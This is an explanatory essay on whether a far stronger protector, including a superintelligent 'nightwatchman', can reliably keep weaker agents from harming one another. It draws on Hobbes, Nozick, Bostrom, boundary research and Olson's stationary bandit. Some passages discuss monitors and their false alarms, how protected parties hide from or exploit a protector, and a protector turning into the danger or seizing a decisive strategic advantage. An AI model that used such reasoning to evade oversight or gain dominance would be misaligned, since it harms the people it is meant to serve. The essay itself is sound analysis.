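# Whether powerful agents can reliably protect less capable agents from one another

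## What does it mean to protect weaker agents from one another?

An agent, in this sense, is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, a government or perhaps a machine. A strong agent can sometimes stop much weaker ones from attacking, robbing or enslaving each other. Political philosophers have long argued about when such protection works and what the people who live under it lose. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the question again because a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, might one day hold more power over people than any king has had.

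Suppose Ada, Ben and Cai farm the same valley, and each keeps a barn full of grain. Any of them can break into a neighbour's barn at night, and any two can together drive the third off the land. Dov lives on the hill above and is strong enough to stop all three at once. If he takes on the task of protecting the farmers from one another, he is the *protector* and they are the *protected parties*. Each farmer is both a possible victim and a possible thief, so Dov cannot just side with the good ones. A *violation* is anything one farmer does to another that Dov's rules forbid, such as emptying a barn.

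A powerful agent, Dov, could help a group of weaker farmers in three ways. He could leave their grain alone, which is restraint. He could drive off bandits from the next valley, which is external defence. Or he could stop one farmer, Ben, from robbing another, Ada, which is internal protection. Only the third protects the weak from one another, but people often use evidence about restraint or external defence to judge whether the powerful can provide it.

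The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes distinguished between protecting people from one another and defending them against outsiders. In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he wanted a ruler who would guard people against both "the invasion of foreigners, and the injuries of one another". He also saw that people who unite to beat a foreign enemy go back to fighting each other once the enemy has gone or they disagree about who the enemy is.

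The American philosopher Robert Nozick reached the same point from the opposite direction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people without a government who band together for defence, each answering the others' calls for help. Sooner or later two members quarrel and both call for help. If the group stayed out of it, it would tend to split into warring factions, and aggressors would join as many such groups as they could to gain immunity from retaliation. So a group formed to repel attackers has to judge which of its own members is in the right, or it falls apart.

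Restraint is a separate matter again. Dov might keep the barns perfectly safe from burglars and then take half the grain himself every autumn. And a protector who cares about nothing except reducing violations may have a reason to commit some. Nozick's example is a mob, enraged by a crime, that will go on killing and burning unless someone punishes a man for it. The man is innocent. If the aim is the smallest total of violations, the protector should punish him anyway. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights" and set against it the idea of side constraints: limits on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of preventing violations. Unless Dov works under something like a side constraint, the farmers may only have swapped one source of danger for another. (Nozick largely avoided the question of whether side constraints give way when the alternative is a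 catastrophe. It is a hard question, and it gets harder as the protector's task gets bigger.)

### Hobbes's argument for a common power

Why would the farmers need Dov at all? Perhaps they could just agree to leave each other alone. Hobbes's argument that they could not, which begins in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, goes roughly like this:

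1. People are roughly equal in power. Some are stronger or cleverer, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. In *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen* Hobbes turned this into a definition: equals are those who can do equal things to each other, and killing is the greatest thing anyone can do.
2. Equal ability gives equal hope. When two people want something that they cannot both have, each thinks he has a chance of getting it, and they become enemies.
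3. Everyone then has a reason to fear everyone else. Whoever plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to come with joined forces and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty. The invaders, once they have moved in, face the same danger from the next lot.
4. The most reasonable response to this fear is to strike first. Hobbes called it "anticipation": overpower as many people as possible, until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a threat.
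5. Only a common power can end the danger. Promises cannot, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A small alliance cannot, because a few extra fighters on the other side tip the balance. A large crowd cannot either, if its members all follow their own judgment and get in each other's way. People have to hand their strength to one man or one assembly, and for good, not just for one battle or one war.

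Anticipation matters most here because it spreads violence to people who have no wish for it. Ada may drive Ben off his land even if she doesn't want his grain, because she can't tell what he is planning and it is too dangerous to wait and see. Hobbes thought that a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and that anyone who only defends will not hold out against them for long. Besides gain and fear, he named a third motive, glory, which leads people to fight over a word, a smile or a difference of opinion if they take it as a sign of contempt.

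Hobbes defines war as a period in which everyone knows that the others are willing to fight, even if they aren't constantly fighting. Most of the damage he described comes from the uncertainty, because nobody farms, builds or sails if someone else is likely to take the proceeds.

Hobbes drew his evidence mostly from everyday life. People who live under laws and public officers still lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own servants and children. He also pointed to kings, who keep guns and garrisons on their frontiers, and to civil wars, which show how people live once the common power has gone. He conceded that the whole world had probably never lived that way at once.

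Many readers have found Hobbes's picture too gloomy, and scholars still disagree about what drives the conflict in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* lists several readings. People in Hobbes's world may be rational but stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by attacking whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. They may instead be short-sighted, or perhaps most of them would live in peace if not for those whose pride or spite overrules their judgment.

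What a protector should do depends on which reading is right. If the farmers are rational and afraid, a believable threat to punish whoever attacks first may be enough, because it removes the reason to strike first. If Ben is spiteful, the threat may not deter him, and Dov will have to physically block him. Hobbes wrote about both fear and pride, so a protector who takes him seriously should plan for both.

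Even someone who accepts every step may doubt the remedy. Nozick objected that anyone who defends the state by imagining the worst possible anarchy ought to compare it with the worst possible state, future states included, and he thought the anarchy would win. (John Locke, writing soon after Hobbes, also preferred life without government to the arbitrary power of an absolute sovereign.)

Dov does not really fit Hobbes's argument. Hobbes's sovereign is an ordinary person, or an assembly of them, and gets his strength from subjects who agree to lend it. If they stop, he is as easy to kill as anyone else. Hobbes also held, in *Leviathan*, that subjects have a duty to obey only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. Dov's strength is his own. Hobbes considered such a case in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, where he wrote that if there had been a man of "power irresistible",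 he could have ruled and defended everybody "according to his own discretion", without anyone's agreement. Hobbes was thinking of God, but the point applies to any protector who is far stronger than everyone else. Dov is strong enough to keep the peace without the farmers' help, so he can also ignore them if they withdraw their consent.

### Nightwatchmen, singletons and decisive leads

Hobbes wanted the common power to have unlimited authority. Classical liberals favored a much more limited *nightwatchman state*, which protects all its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does almost nothing else. Nozick argued that no larger state is justified. In his view, a state may not force some citizens to help others, and may not forbid people things for their own good.

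The word "all" in that definition distinguishes the nightwatchman from what Nozick called an "ultraminimal" state, which keeps a monopoly on force (apart from immediate self-defence) but protects only those who buy its protection. If Dov were ultraminimal, he would not stop Ben from raiding Cai's barn in any year when Cai couldn't pay, and he would not allow Cai to retaliate. In principle, any protector, including a machine, could take on the nightwatchman's short list of duties.

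The term *singleton* refers to a distribution of power rather than a job, as "nightwatchman" does. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In Bostrom's account, this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

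A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. The people inside it can have conflicting goals. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

Bostrom remarked that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", for instance to guarantee security. Such a singleton would be a nightwatchman, and is probably the most attractive version of a very strong protector. But a singleton need not be a nightwatchman, because the power to prevent threats in Bostrom's definition covers only threats to the singleton itself. A world dictator who crushed every rebellion but did nothing about burglary would still meet the definition.

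A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world, so that no rival or coalition could stop it. Gaining one is a possible route to becoming a singleton. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead is relative to its time, so technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since it might require safety from every present and future attack.

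Protecting weaker agents from one another takes more than overwhelming force. Even if Dov can burn down the whole valley, he still does not know who broke into Ada's barn. It is also uncertain whether anyone will gain that much power over everyone else. Much AI policy thinking assumes that a sufficiently advanced AI would give its owner such an advantage, and pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets out to test that assumption one pathway at a time.

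### Four conditions of reliability

Dov's protection is reliable only if all of the following hold together:

- He can enforce the rules. He has to see a violation coming and block it, or else punish violations dependably enough that few people try.
- He wants to. A Dov who could stop Ben but does not care will watch him walk off with the grain.
- He goes on wanting to. The farmers need protection next year as well, after Dov has grown bored or old, or (if "Dov" is an institution or a machine) after new leaders or new versions have taken over.
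- He does not himself become the danger. Even a Dov who sincerely wants to end theft among the farmers might tax them into starvation, or lock them all in their houses.

Engineers would say that these conditions are in series. A series system, in the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, is one that works only if every one of its units works. If the units fail independently, the chance that the whole system works is the product of the chances for each unit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four conditions has a 95% chance of holding over some period:

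0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

A protector with a 95% chance of meeting each condition would then fail nearly one time in five. To have a 95% chance of meeting them all, it would need a chance of about 98.7% on each.

Assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple, but the assumption is probably false. It means that the failure of one condition makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. A protector who stops caring about the farmers might well start robbing them too, so the failures would tend to occur together. If each condition has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold could be anywhere from 80%, if no two failures ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do.

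The bigger worry is that improving one probability may lower another. If Dov builds a watchtower over every farmyard, his chance of being able to enforce the rules rises from 95% to 99%. But the towers would also be very useful for controlling the farmers, so the chance that he stays harmless falls from 95% to 90%. Multiplying the probabilities again gives an overall chance of about 80%, slightly worse than without the towers.

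### Petty theft and irreversible catastrophe

How high the total needs to be depends on how much harm a single failure does. Existing states are not very good at *prevention*, which means blocking violations before they happen. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, pointed out that they can't monitor and intercept people well enough to make it "virtually impossible" for a person or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act. Societies can tolerate this for theft because *deterrence*, the threat of later punishment, puts off many thieves, and a victim can often get the grain back or be paid for it.

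Bostrom then imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He expected that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Some of these people belong to what he called the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Threats of punishment do little to deter them, so the protector has to rely on prevention. Bostrom noted that the more destruction a single act can cause, the harder it can be to carry out and still put civilization at risk.

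The two standards are far apart. Suppose people attempt a certain crime 1,000 times a year and the protector blocks 99% of the attempts, so ten succeed. That is a very good record if the crime is breaking into barns, but if it is blowing up a city, ten cities are destroyed each year. To bring the expected number of successes down to one in a century, the protector would have to block 99.999% of attempts.

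Meeting a standard like that takes a great deal of surveillance and power to intervene. Bostrom thought that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. But the protector would have to meet the strict standard too. The farmers can tolerate a 1% chance that Dov fails to catch Ben one night, but not a 1% chance that he enslaves the valley, because they would have no way to undo it. In a singleton, as Bostrom put it, "all the eggs are in one basket", so the chance that it becomes the danger has to be extremely low, even if its only job is to stop the theft of grain.

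## How can a powerful agent stop weaker ones from harming each other?

Cai wakes up one morning and finds his barn empty. Before Dov can do anything useful about it, he has to get through a sequence of steps:

1. State a rule. The farmers need to know beforehand that Dov forbids them to empty each other's barns.
2. Detect a breach. Dov has to learn that somebody took the grain, and that Cai didn't just sell it.
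3. Attribute it. Was it Ada or Ben?
4. Decide. Dov has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and what response it justifies.
5. Act in time. If he wants to block the theft, he must finish all this before the grain leaves the barn. If he only wants to punish it he has longer, but the thief must still be within reach.

Overwhelming strength helps mostly with the last step. Mistakes at the start carry through to the end, since Dov can't tell that someone has broken a rule if nobody is sure what it forbids.

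### Why "do no harm" is hard to enforce

A rule that the farmers must not harm one another has to specify what counts as harm. If Ben builds a mill, charges half of what Ada charges at hers, and puts her out of business, she loses more than most burglars would take, yet most legal systems allow it. A surgeon who cuts open Ada's leg damages the leg and may save her life. If Ben sees a flood coming and doesn't bother to wake Cai, whether he has harmed Cai depends on what we compare the outcome with. Cai is worse off than if Ben had woken him, but no worse off than if Ben had never existed.

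Almost anything one farmer does makes another slightly worse off, if only through the smoke from his chimney. A protector who enforced "no harm" literally would therefore end up controlling almost everything people do.

Rules about force and property, like those of the nightwatchman state, avoid much of this. Dov only has to check whether Ben took Ada's grain without her permission, which is easier than working out whether she is worse off. Such rules also leave people free to compete and to make their own mistakes. But they allow some very nasty behaviour, such as Ben letting Cai drown, and they rest on an earlier decision about who owns what. If Ben's grandfather stole a field from Ada's grandfather, a protector who enforces today's property lines helps Ben keep stolen land.

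### Boundaries between agents

Some AI safety researchers have looked for a rule that depends less on local custom. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the researcher Andrew Critch tried to define mathematically what separates a living thing from its surroundings. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. He divides the world at each moment into four parts, which for Ada would be roughly these:

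- V, the "viscera": her insides, including her thoughts.
- P, the passive boundary: what she perceives, which the outside world mostly controls.
- A, the active boundary: what she does, which her insides mostly control.
- E, the environment: everything else.

With a perfect boundary, the world could affect Ada's insides only through her perceptions, and her insides could affect the world only through her actions. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, which is the amount that learning one thing helps you to predict another when you already know a third. The inward leak, or "infiltration", over one step of time is

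I(V_next, A_next ; E_now | V_now, A_now, P_now)

Suppose you already know everything about Ada at this moment, including all that she perceives. The measure is how much better you could predict her next state and action if you also knew the state of the world around her. If it is zero, everything that reaches her insides comes through her senses. It is much larger when a knife is on its way to her stomach. "Exfiltration" is the leak in the other direction, when information about her insides gets out by some route other than her actions.

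An agent can cross another's boundary without violating it. In Critch's example, two single-celled creatures, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to swap DNA. Alex's crossing is not a violation if Alex leaves Bailey's decision-making intact and Bailey "decides" to open up. Critch also suspects, but has not proved, that colonies of living things tend to settle on standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries. If so, a protector could hope that very different agents would accept the same rule.

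The researcher David Dalrymple, better known as davidad, relies heavily on this idea. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" of December 2022, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces, holds that there is a set of human-understandable features of possible futures that can feasibly be kept close to zero, and that keeping them all there would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. (Deontic means having to do with duties and prohibitions.) His main candidates for these features are violations of human boundaries. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* describes a version that would not require a superintelligent system to care about humans. People would keep the system confined and take from it only plans for limited tasks over limited periods, after verifying that the plans meet safety criteria such as not violating anyone's boundaries.

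Protecting boundaries would not be sufficient by itself. In the exchange *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agreed that it would cover a lot of safety but not all of it, and that people would probably have to specify some other things separately, such as clean air and water. He also pointed out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon's scalpel from piercing the skin, and the patient could do nothing about it. The remedy would be some kind of protocol by which people open their boundaries to each other, but davidad did not see how to work out the mathematics.

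A reader of the same exchange raised harder cases, asking whether euthanasia is always a violation, when a fetus or baby gets a boundary of its own, and how much of a toxin Ben can feed to Ada before he violates her boundary, given that he exhales carbon dioxide near her all day. The reader also pointed out that property lines and town borders vary with culture and local law, so somebody has to choose them. A critic in the discussion of *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubted that any single rule could come close to capturing good conduct.

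Critch's measure also misses harm done through speech. When a con man talks Ada out of her savings or a robber threatens her, the words reach her through her ears, so neither man causes any infiltration in the technical sense. A nightwatchman forbids fraud and extortion explicitly, and a protector of boundaries would probably have to do the same.

A more basic gap is that a system whose own plans never violate a boundary might still stand by while Ben stabs Ada. To protect her, it has to find the boundaries between other agents, watch them, and sometimes cross Ben's to defend hers.

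### No slavery, no torture

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a scenario in which governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the epilogue, people divide up the resources of distant galaxies and can run their shares much as they like, under a few universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture.

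Hardly anybody objects to those two rules, so they show what difficulties remain even when people agree. According to the scenario's supplement on space governance, even an advanced superintelligence might have to think hard to find their exact limits. To enforce a ban on torture, a protector has to know which experiences are bad for the mind that has them, and many of those minds may be nothing like human ones. It also has to know whether anything can excuse a bad experience. The supplement gives the example of a bad experience that might be necessary for a very good life.

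Slavery is also a hard case. The essay *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, which criticises the AI 2040 scenario's epilogue, assumes that people can't sell themselves into slavery, however willing they are, and most people would agree. If they are right, consent can distinguish surgery from a stabbing but can't turn slavery into employment, so a protector needs another principle to determine when consent counts.

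In the discussion of the essay, one reader worried that people would copy themselves to claim more than their share of resources. Someone replied that the law could treat all the copies as parts of a single entity. That might well stop the fraud, but if a copy is legally part of its original, a person could force a thousand of his copies to work for him without legally enslaving anyone.

The same reply held that forcing your own goals on your offspring could count as a violation of the universal rules. Perhaps it could, although a parent might instead design a child from the start to enjoy obeying. Such a child never had a will of its own for anybody to overrule. (Ordinary parents also shape what their children want, so the rule can't just forbid that.)

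One response is to let the protector settle such questions, since it may be much better at philosophy than the parties it protects. But those parties would then find it hard to tell whether the protector was interpreting the rule or changing it. Another option is to enforce each rule only in clear cases and leave disputed cases to a slower public process. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research group Forethought, proposes putting a superintelligent nightwatchman in every star system that people settle and letting legitimate authorities change the rules, for example by a vote of everyone. Forethought admits that this is a delicate balance, because a code that is too broad and too hard to change could prevent moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would leave openings for rogue actors.

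### When is the threat of punishment enough?

Suppose the farmers do settle on a clear rule against theft. The cheapest way to enforce it is deterrence. Let G be what Ben would gain from a theft, p the probability that Dov punishes him for it, and F what the punishment would cost him. If Ben weighs nothing but his expected gains and losses, the threat deters him when

p × F > G

With a gain of 10 and a probability of 0.2, the penalty has to be above 50. (This assumes that Ben keeps the grain even if Dov catches him. If Dov takes it back, Ben only gets to enjoy it 80% of the time, and a penalty above 40 is enough.)

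The probability p comes from the steps of enforcement. Perhaps somebody notices 80% of thefts, Dov traces half of those to the thief, and in half of the traced cases the evidence is good enough to act on:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

If Ben then learns to cover his tracks, so that Dov can trace only one theft in twenty, p falls to 0.02 and the penalty has to be above 500. Ben's whole farm may not be worth that much. Dov can make up for poor detection by raising fines only until they equal everything Ben owns.

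Mistakes about innocent people weaken the threat as well. Suppose that there is a probability q that Dov punishes Ben even if Ben has done nothing. Ben can no longer keep himself safe by being honest, so all that deters him is the difference that stealing makes:

(p − q) × F > G

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, the penalty has to be above 100 to deter Ben from stealing. If p and q are equal, no penalty will deter him.

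Where the condition holds, deterrence lets Dov stay on his hill most nights and the farmers keep most of their privacy. But deterrence is not enough to prevent crimes that a society can't survive, because a few people will ignore any threat, and afterwards there may be nobody left to punish them. Forethought's most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a different state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. It is far from clear that anyone could cause this. Forethought mentions Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that triggering it deliberately will ever be possible.

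An attack on the protector has a similar structure. If Ben's plan is to poison Dov, he faces punishment only if the plan fails.

A protector can take very little away from an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. Penalties work on people because people own things, want to be free, and expect to be around next year. An AI agent may own nothing, in which case a fine has no effect. Locking it up may not achieve much either if another copy with the same goals is running elsewhere. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the standard tools for keeping human agents in line, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work on AI agents. The paper's reasons are that AI agents make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at a speed and scale no human agent could match. It is about people controlling the agents that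 work for them, but a protector who polices such agents has the same difficulties. The protector can't easily tell whether harm was accidental or planned, and the harm may be complete before anyone has looked at the evidence.

The law could give AIs something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue for letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs done to them. A court could then deter an AI that wants to keep its property by threatening to fine it. This seems promising for AIs with modest aims. It won't do much to deter an AI that would give up everything it owns for a goal that humans hate, any more than prison deters Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

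### Blocking every attempt

When threats aren't enough, Dov has to stop violations as they happen. Suppose he stops any given attempt with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is then

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

So he probably lets at least one through. After about 693 attempts, the chance that he has stopped every one falls to 50%. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 1,000, he would need about a 99.999% chance of stopping each one.

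If Ben loses nothing by failing, he can try every night and make 1,000 attempts by himself in less than three years. Prevention therefore works much better with a little deterrence added. When Dov stops 99.9% of attempts and a success is worth 10 to Ben, each attempt is worth only 0.01 to him on average, so even a tiny punishment for getting caught outweighs that. The people who keep trying will mostly be those who don't mind the punishment.

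Forethought asks for "100% reliability" from its nightwatchmen, and explains in a note that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, should be well below one. If there are a billion attempts to get past the nightwatchmen, the chance of each one succeeding has to be far below one in a billion. Forethought concedes that nobody can build anything so reliable today, but thinks that backups, error correction and formally verified software might get there. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It is powerful, but if the specification defines slavery badly, a verified program will enforce that bad definition.

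The arithmetic above treats attempts as independent, but real ones usually aren't. If Ben finds a tunnel under the watchtower and tells his friends, one failure turns into fifty, unless Dov finds the tunnel and fills it in, which makes every later attempt harder. Most security improves by learning from failures like this. That is good enough for protecting barns, but it doesn't help when an attacker only has to succeed once.

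Dov could also catch more violations by being more suspicious, but he would stop more innocent people. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent acts, and one act in 10,000 is a violation. Out of a million acts, 100 are violations and 999,900 are innocent. The monitor flags 99 of the violations and about 9,999 of the innocent acts, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are for actual violations.

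The monitor is working properly, but violations are so rare that even a small error rate on innocent acts produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Dov can reduce the false alarms by checking each alarm again. If a second check is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 98 violations and 100 innocent acts remain flagged. A third check leaves 97 violations and one innocent act, so about 99% of the remaining alarms are correct, but Dov has missed three violations instead of one. The checks have to draw on different evidence, since copies of the same monitor would repeat its mistakes. They also take time, which Dov doesn't have if Ben is already holding a torch to the barn.

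A sensible protector would require stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if it were mistaken. Stopping a cart at the gate for a minute does an innocent driver very little harm, so Dov can do it on weak evidence, but he should be nearly certain before he locks the driver up. But some innocent acts can't safely be interrupted even briefly. If Dov stops a surgeon for a minute halfway through an operation, the patient may die.

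### How protected parties exploit their protector

The example so far assumes that violations occur at a fixed rate, but real farmers would study Dov as closely as he studies them and adjust their behavior.

The simplest adjustment is to hide. If Dov searches only carts that carry more than ten sacks, Ben will take nine at a time. He can also choose violations that look innocent. Forethought gives an example from trade between distant settlers, in which Earl pays Andy to run computer copies of Earl. Earl would find it hard to check that Andy is running them, because from far away a computer running copies of Earl looks about the same as one running something else. A protector who wants to prevent digital slavery has the same problem with every large building full of computers, which might hold contented workers, slaves, or no minds at all. Forethought concludes that the nightwatchman, or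 a delegate it trusts, would probably need to be able to audit what people do with their computers.

Ben can also use Dov's strength against Ada. He might insult her every day for a month until she finally hits him in front of the watchtower. If the rule forbids only hitting, Ada is the one who broke it. Or he might leave three of Cai's sacks in her barn and wait for the search. Ben gains more from such tricks when Dov is stronger and more feared, because Dov can then do things to Ada that Ben could never do alone. Dov can discourage framing by punishing false accusers as severely as he would punish the crime they invent, but he then has to tell lies from honest mistakes, or nobody will dare to report anything.

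Protected agents may also take more risks because they expect to be rescued. Insurers call this moral hazard. People with fire insurance, for example, may be less careful with candles. The political scientist Alan Kuperman applied the idea to war in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008). One of his main cases is Kosovo, where ethnic Albanians kept up a mostly peaceful resistance to Serbian rule for much of the 1990s. Rebels who were far too weak to win alone then began to attack the police. Serbian forces retaliated, killing civilians, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia. Kuperman argued that the rebels expected the retaliation to bring in outside powers, and that the hope of rescue therefore helped cause the killing that the rescuers wanted to stop. He suggested that outsiders refuse to help armed rebels unless the government's response is grossly disproportionate.

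His critics doubt that the effect is common. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012) that there is little evidence of a general link between the prospect of intervention and rebellion. Outside powers rescue people so rarely that rebels would be rash to count on it, and people have other reasons to rebel, such as repression. A policy of staying out also creates moral hazard, because a government that expects no interference has less reason to show restraint.

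The critics' point about rarity seems strong as a reading of recent history. But it doesn't help the case for reliable protection, because the farmers certainly could count on a Dov who always came. It would help if Dov also stopped the provocation. The gamble that Kuperman described works only if the protector allows the first attack and then intervenes against the retaliation. If Dov blocks Ada's punch and Ben's reply equally quickly, neither of them gains anything by starting a fight.

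A milder form of moral hazard would remain. Farmers who trust Dov will stop locking their barns, and after a generation they may not know how. This is a reasonable way to save effort as long as he does his job, but if he ever stops, they will be worse off than if he had never come.

### What greater intelligence changes

If Dov were a superintelligence, the obstacles that come from limited attention and poor reasoning would shrink. A machine that can run many copies of itself could watch every barn at once and decide what to do before Ben had lifted the latch. It could also combine faint clues that a human detective would overlook, and so miss fewer violations while raising fewer false alarms. In the example above, 99% of the monitor's alarms would be correct if it wrongly flagged only one innocent act in a million. No human police force could be that accurate across a whole society, but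 a much better reasoner with good data might. It would also be much harder to fool with planted evidence, such as the three sacks.

Still, protection depends on the gap in ability between the protector and the protected, who may be getting cleverer too. If Ben has an adviser nearly as intelligent as Dov, his hiding places and frame-ups will improve as fast as Dov's detective work. Forethought proposes that the nightwatchman keep a decisive strategic advantage within its star system. It would watch for industrial build-up and new superintelligences, and make sure that each was either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it. The protected parties could then become more powerful only in ways that preserved the nightwatchman's advantage.

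Even a superintelligence might not be able to resolve disagreements about the rules. It could tell the farmers exactly what follows from each definition of slavery, which would probably clear up a lot of confusion. But two farmers might understand euthanasia perfectly and still want different rules about it. More reasoning would settle that disagreement only if moral questions have answers that a good enough mind could find, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

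Even a superintelligent protector needs evidence. If two situations look exactly alike from where it stands, it can't tell them apart without moving closer or installing better sensors. So it still has to watch people, and they lose privacy as a result. It also can't react to news before the news reaches it, which becomes a serious limit when the news has to cross interstellar space.

How much monitoring a powerful agent needs depends largely on the rules it enforces. Forethought wants its nightwatchmen to concentrate on dangers to the whole galaxy. They would have to detect superweapons, spacecraft leaving for other stars, and attempts to blind or disable the nightwatchmen themselves, which might mean monitoring every large industrial facility. Forethought hopes this would be enough without anything like the "freedom tags" that Bostrom imagined, which would record what each person does all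 day. It would also accept looser checks on lesser offences such as tax evasion, since missing a few cases would not threaten the universe.

A powerful agent could plausibly stop weaker ones from building superweapons without intrusive surveillance, if superweapons take a lot of heavy industry to build. This is much less plausible for slavery and torture, which need only a cellar or a single computer. To prevent every case of torture, a protector has to be able to look inside every cellar and computer. The strictest rules about how people treat each other in private therefore require the most intrusive surveillance, even though each violation harms far fewer people than a superweapon would.

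The boundary approach has its own problem with surveillance. A note to *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* links exfiltration to privacy and to the absence of mind-reading. On that view, a protector that reads Ben's thoughts to find out whether he is planning a robbery has crossed his boundary, even if he is planning one. A more unsettling version of the point appears in the exchange with davidad, where other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about what goes on inside them. If Dov could scan Ben's brain in detail and simulate it, the idea of a boundary around Ben would no longer make sense from Dov's point of view. Greater intelligence makes this worse, because a more intelligent observer can infer more about what is inside from the same external evidence.

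It may be possible to watch people without learning so much about them. Forethought points to work on "structured transparency", which aims to let an inspector learn one agreed fact and nothing else. A machine could search Ada's barn, report only whether it holds stolen sacks, and erase the rest, which nobody could expect a human constable to do. The farmers would still need to be sure that the machine does only this, since equipment built to find terrorists can also find political dissidents. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power. If it proves impossible to guarantee that the nightwatchman enforces only its narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal.

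## Why would a far stronger agent protect anyone?

Even if Dov can watch every barn in the valley and stop every thief, he still has to choose to do it. The farmers are too weak to make him, so he will keep the peace only if he has some reason of his own.

The protector may value the farmers themselves, either their welfare or their rights. Or he may care only about his own supplies, and benefit when the farmers live in peace. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) makes a similar distinction between ways of aligning AI systems with human values. An AI could arrive at the same moral values as people, or it could accept a contract that benefits both sides. Sekatskaya also considers forcing the AI to comply, but argues that this works only while people keep a permanent advantage over it. People have no such advantage over a far stronger protector.

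Selfishness sounds like the less hopeful motive, yet economists have argued that it can get a ruler surprisingly far.

### The bandit who settles down

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China, taxing people heavily and keeping a lot of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, stood out for using his army to suppress bandits, and apparently most people in his territory much preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled the economist Mancur Olson, since a warlord also steals from people and never leaves. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) gives roughly the following explanation.

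A roving bandit takes all he can, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves behind. People who expect to lose everything grow very little, so there is little to steal. If one bandit settles down, drives the others out and takes only part of each harvest, people can count on keeping the rest. They plant more, and he ends up with more grain than he got from raiding. Olson called him a "stationary bandit". Greed alone can also lead such a ruler to give his subjects some protection from one another, such as by stopping murder and maiming, because each of them is a source of tax.

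Hobbes's subjects agree with one another to set up their ruler. Olson knew of no large society that had got its peace that way, and thought he could explain why. In a society of a million people, someone who helps to keep order bears the whole cost of what he does and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Bands of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers normally manage without a ruler, since each family's share of the benefit is large. (Three farmers would probably manage too, so it is better to imagine thousands of them from here on.)

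If Dov, the stationary bandit, is purely selfish, he will choose the tax rate that brings him the most sacks. If the farmers would grow 200 sacks a year untaxed, and 2.5 fewer for every percentage point of tax, then at a rate of 30% they grow 125 sacks and Dov collects 37.5. At 40%, they grow 100 and he collects 40. At 50%, they grow 75 and he collects 37.5 again. He therefore picks 40%, although the farmers would grow twice as much with no tax.

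At that rate, Dov loses 40 sacks out of every 100 that the valley fails to produce. Olson called a stake of this kind an *encompassing interest*. The larger someone's share of total output, the more reason they have to protect it. A lobby that represents 1% of a country's earning capacity bears only about 1% of the country's losses, so it gains from taking more until the country loses a hundred times what the lobby wins. Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf preying on elk, but the rancher also sends his cattle to slaughter.

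A ruler's encompassing interest also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a plough is worth 20 sacks and brings in 4 sacks of tax a year. Dov gains more by taxing it than by seizing it if he expects to rule for a decade, but not if he expects to lose the valley in two years. If he expects no future there at all, he has the same incentives as a roving bandit.

### A superintelligence that wants zinc

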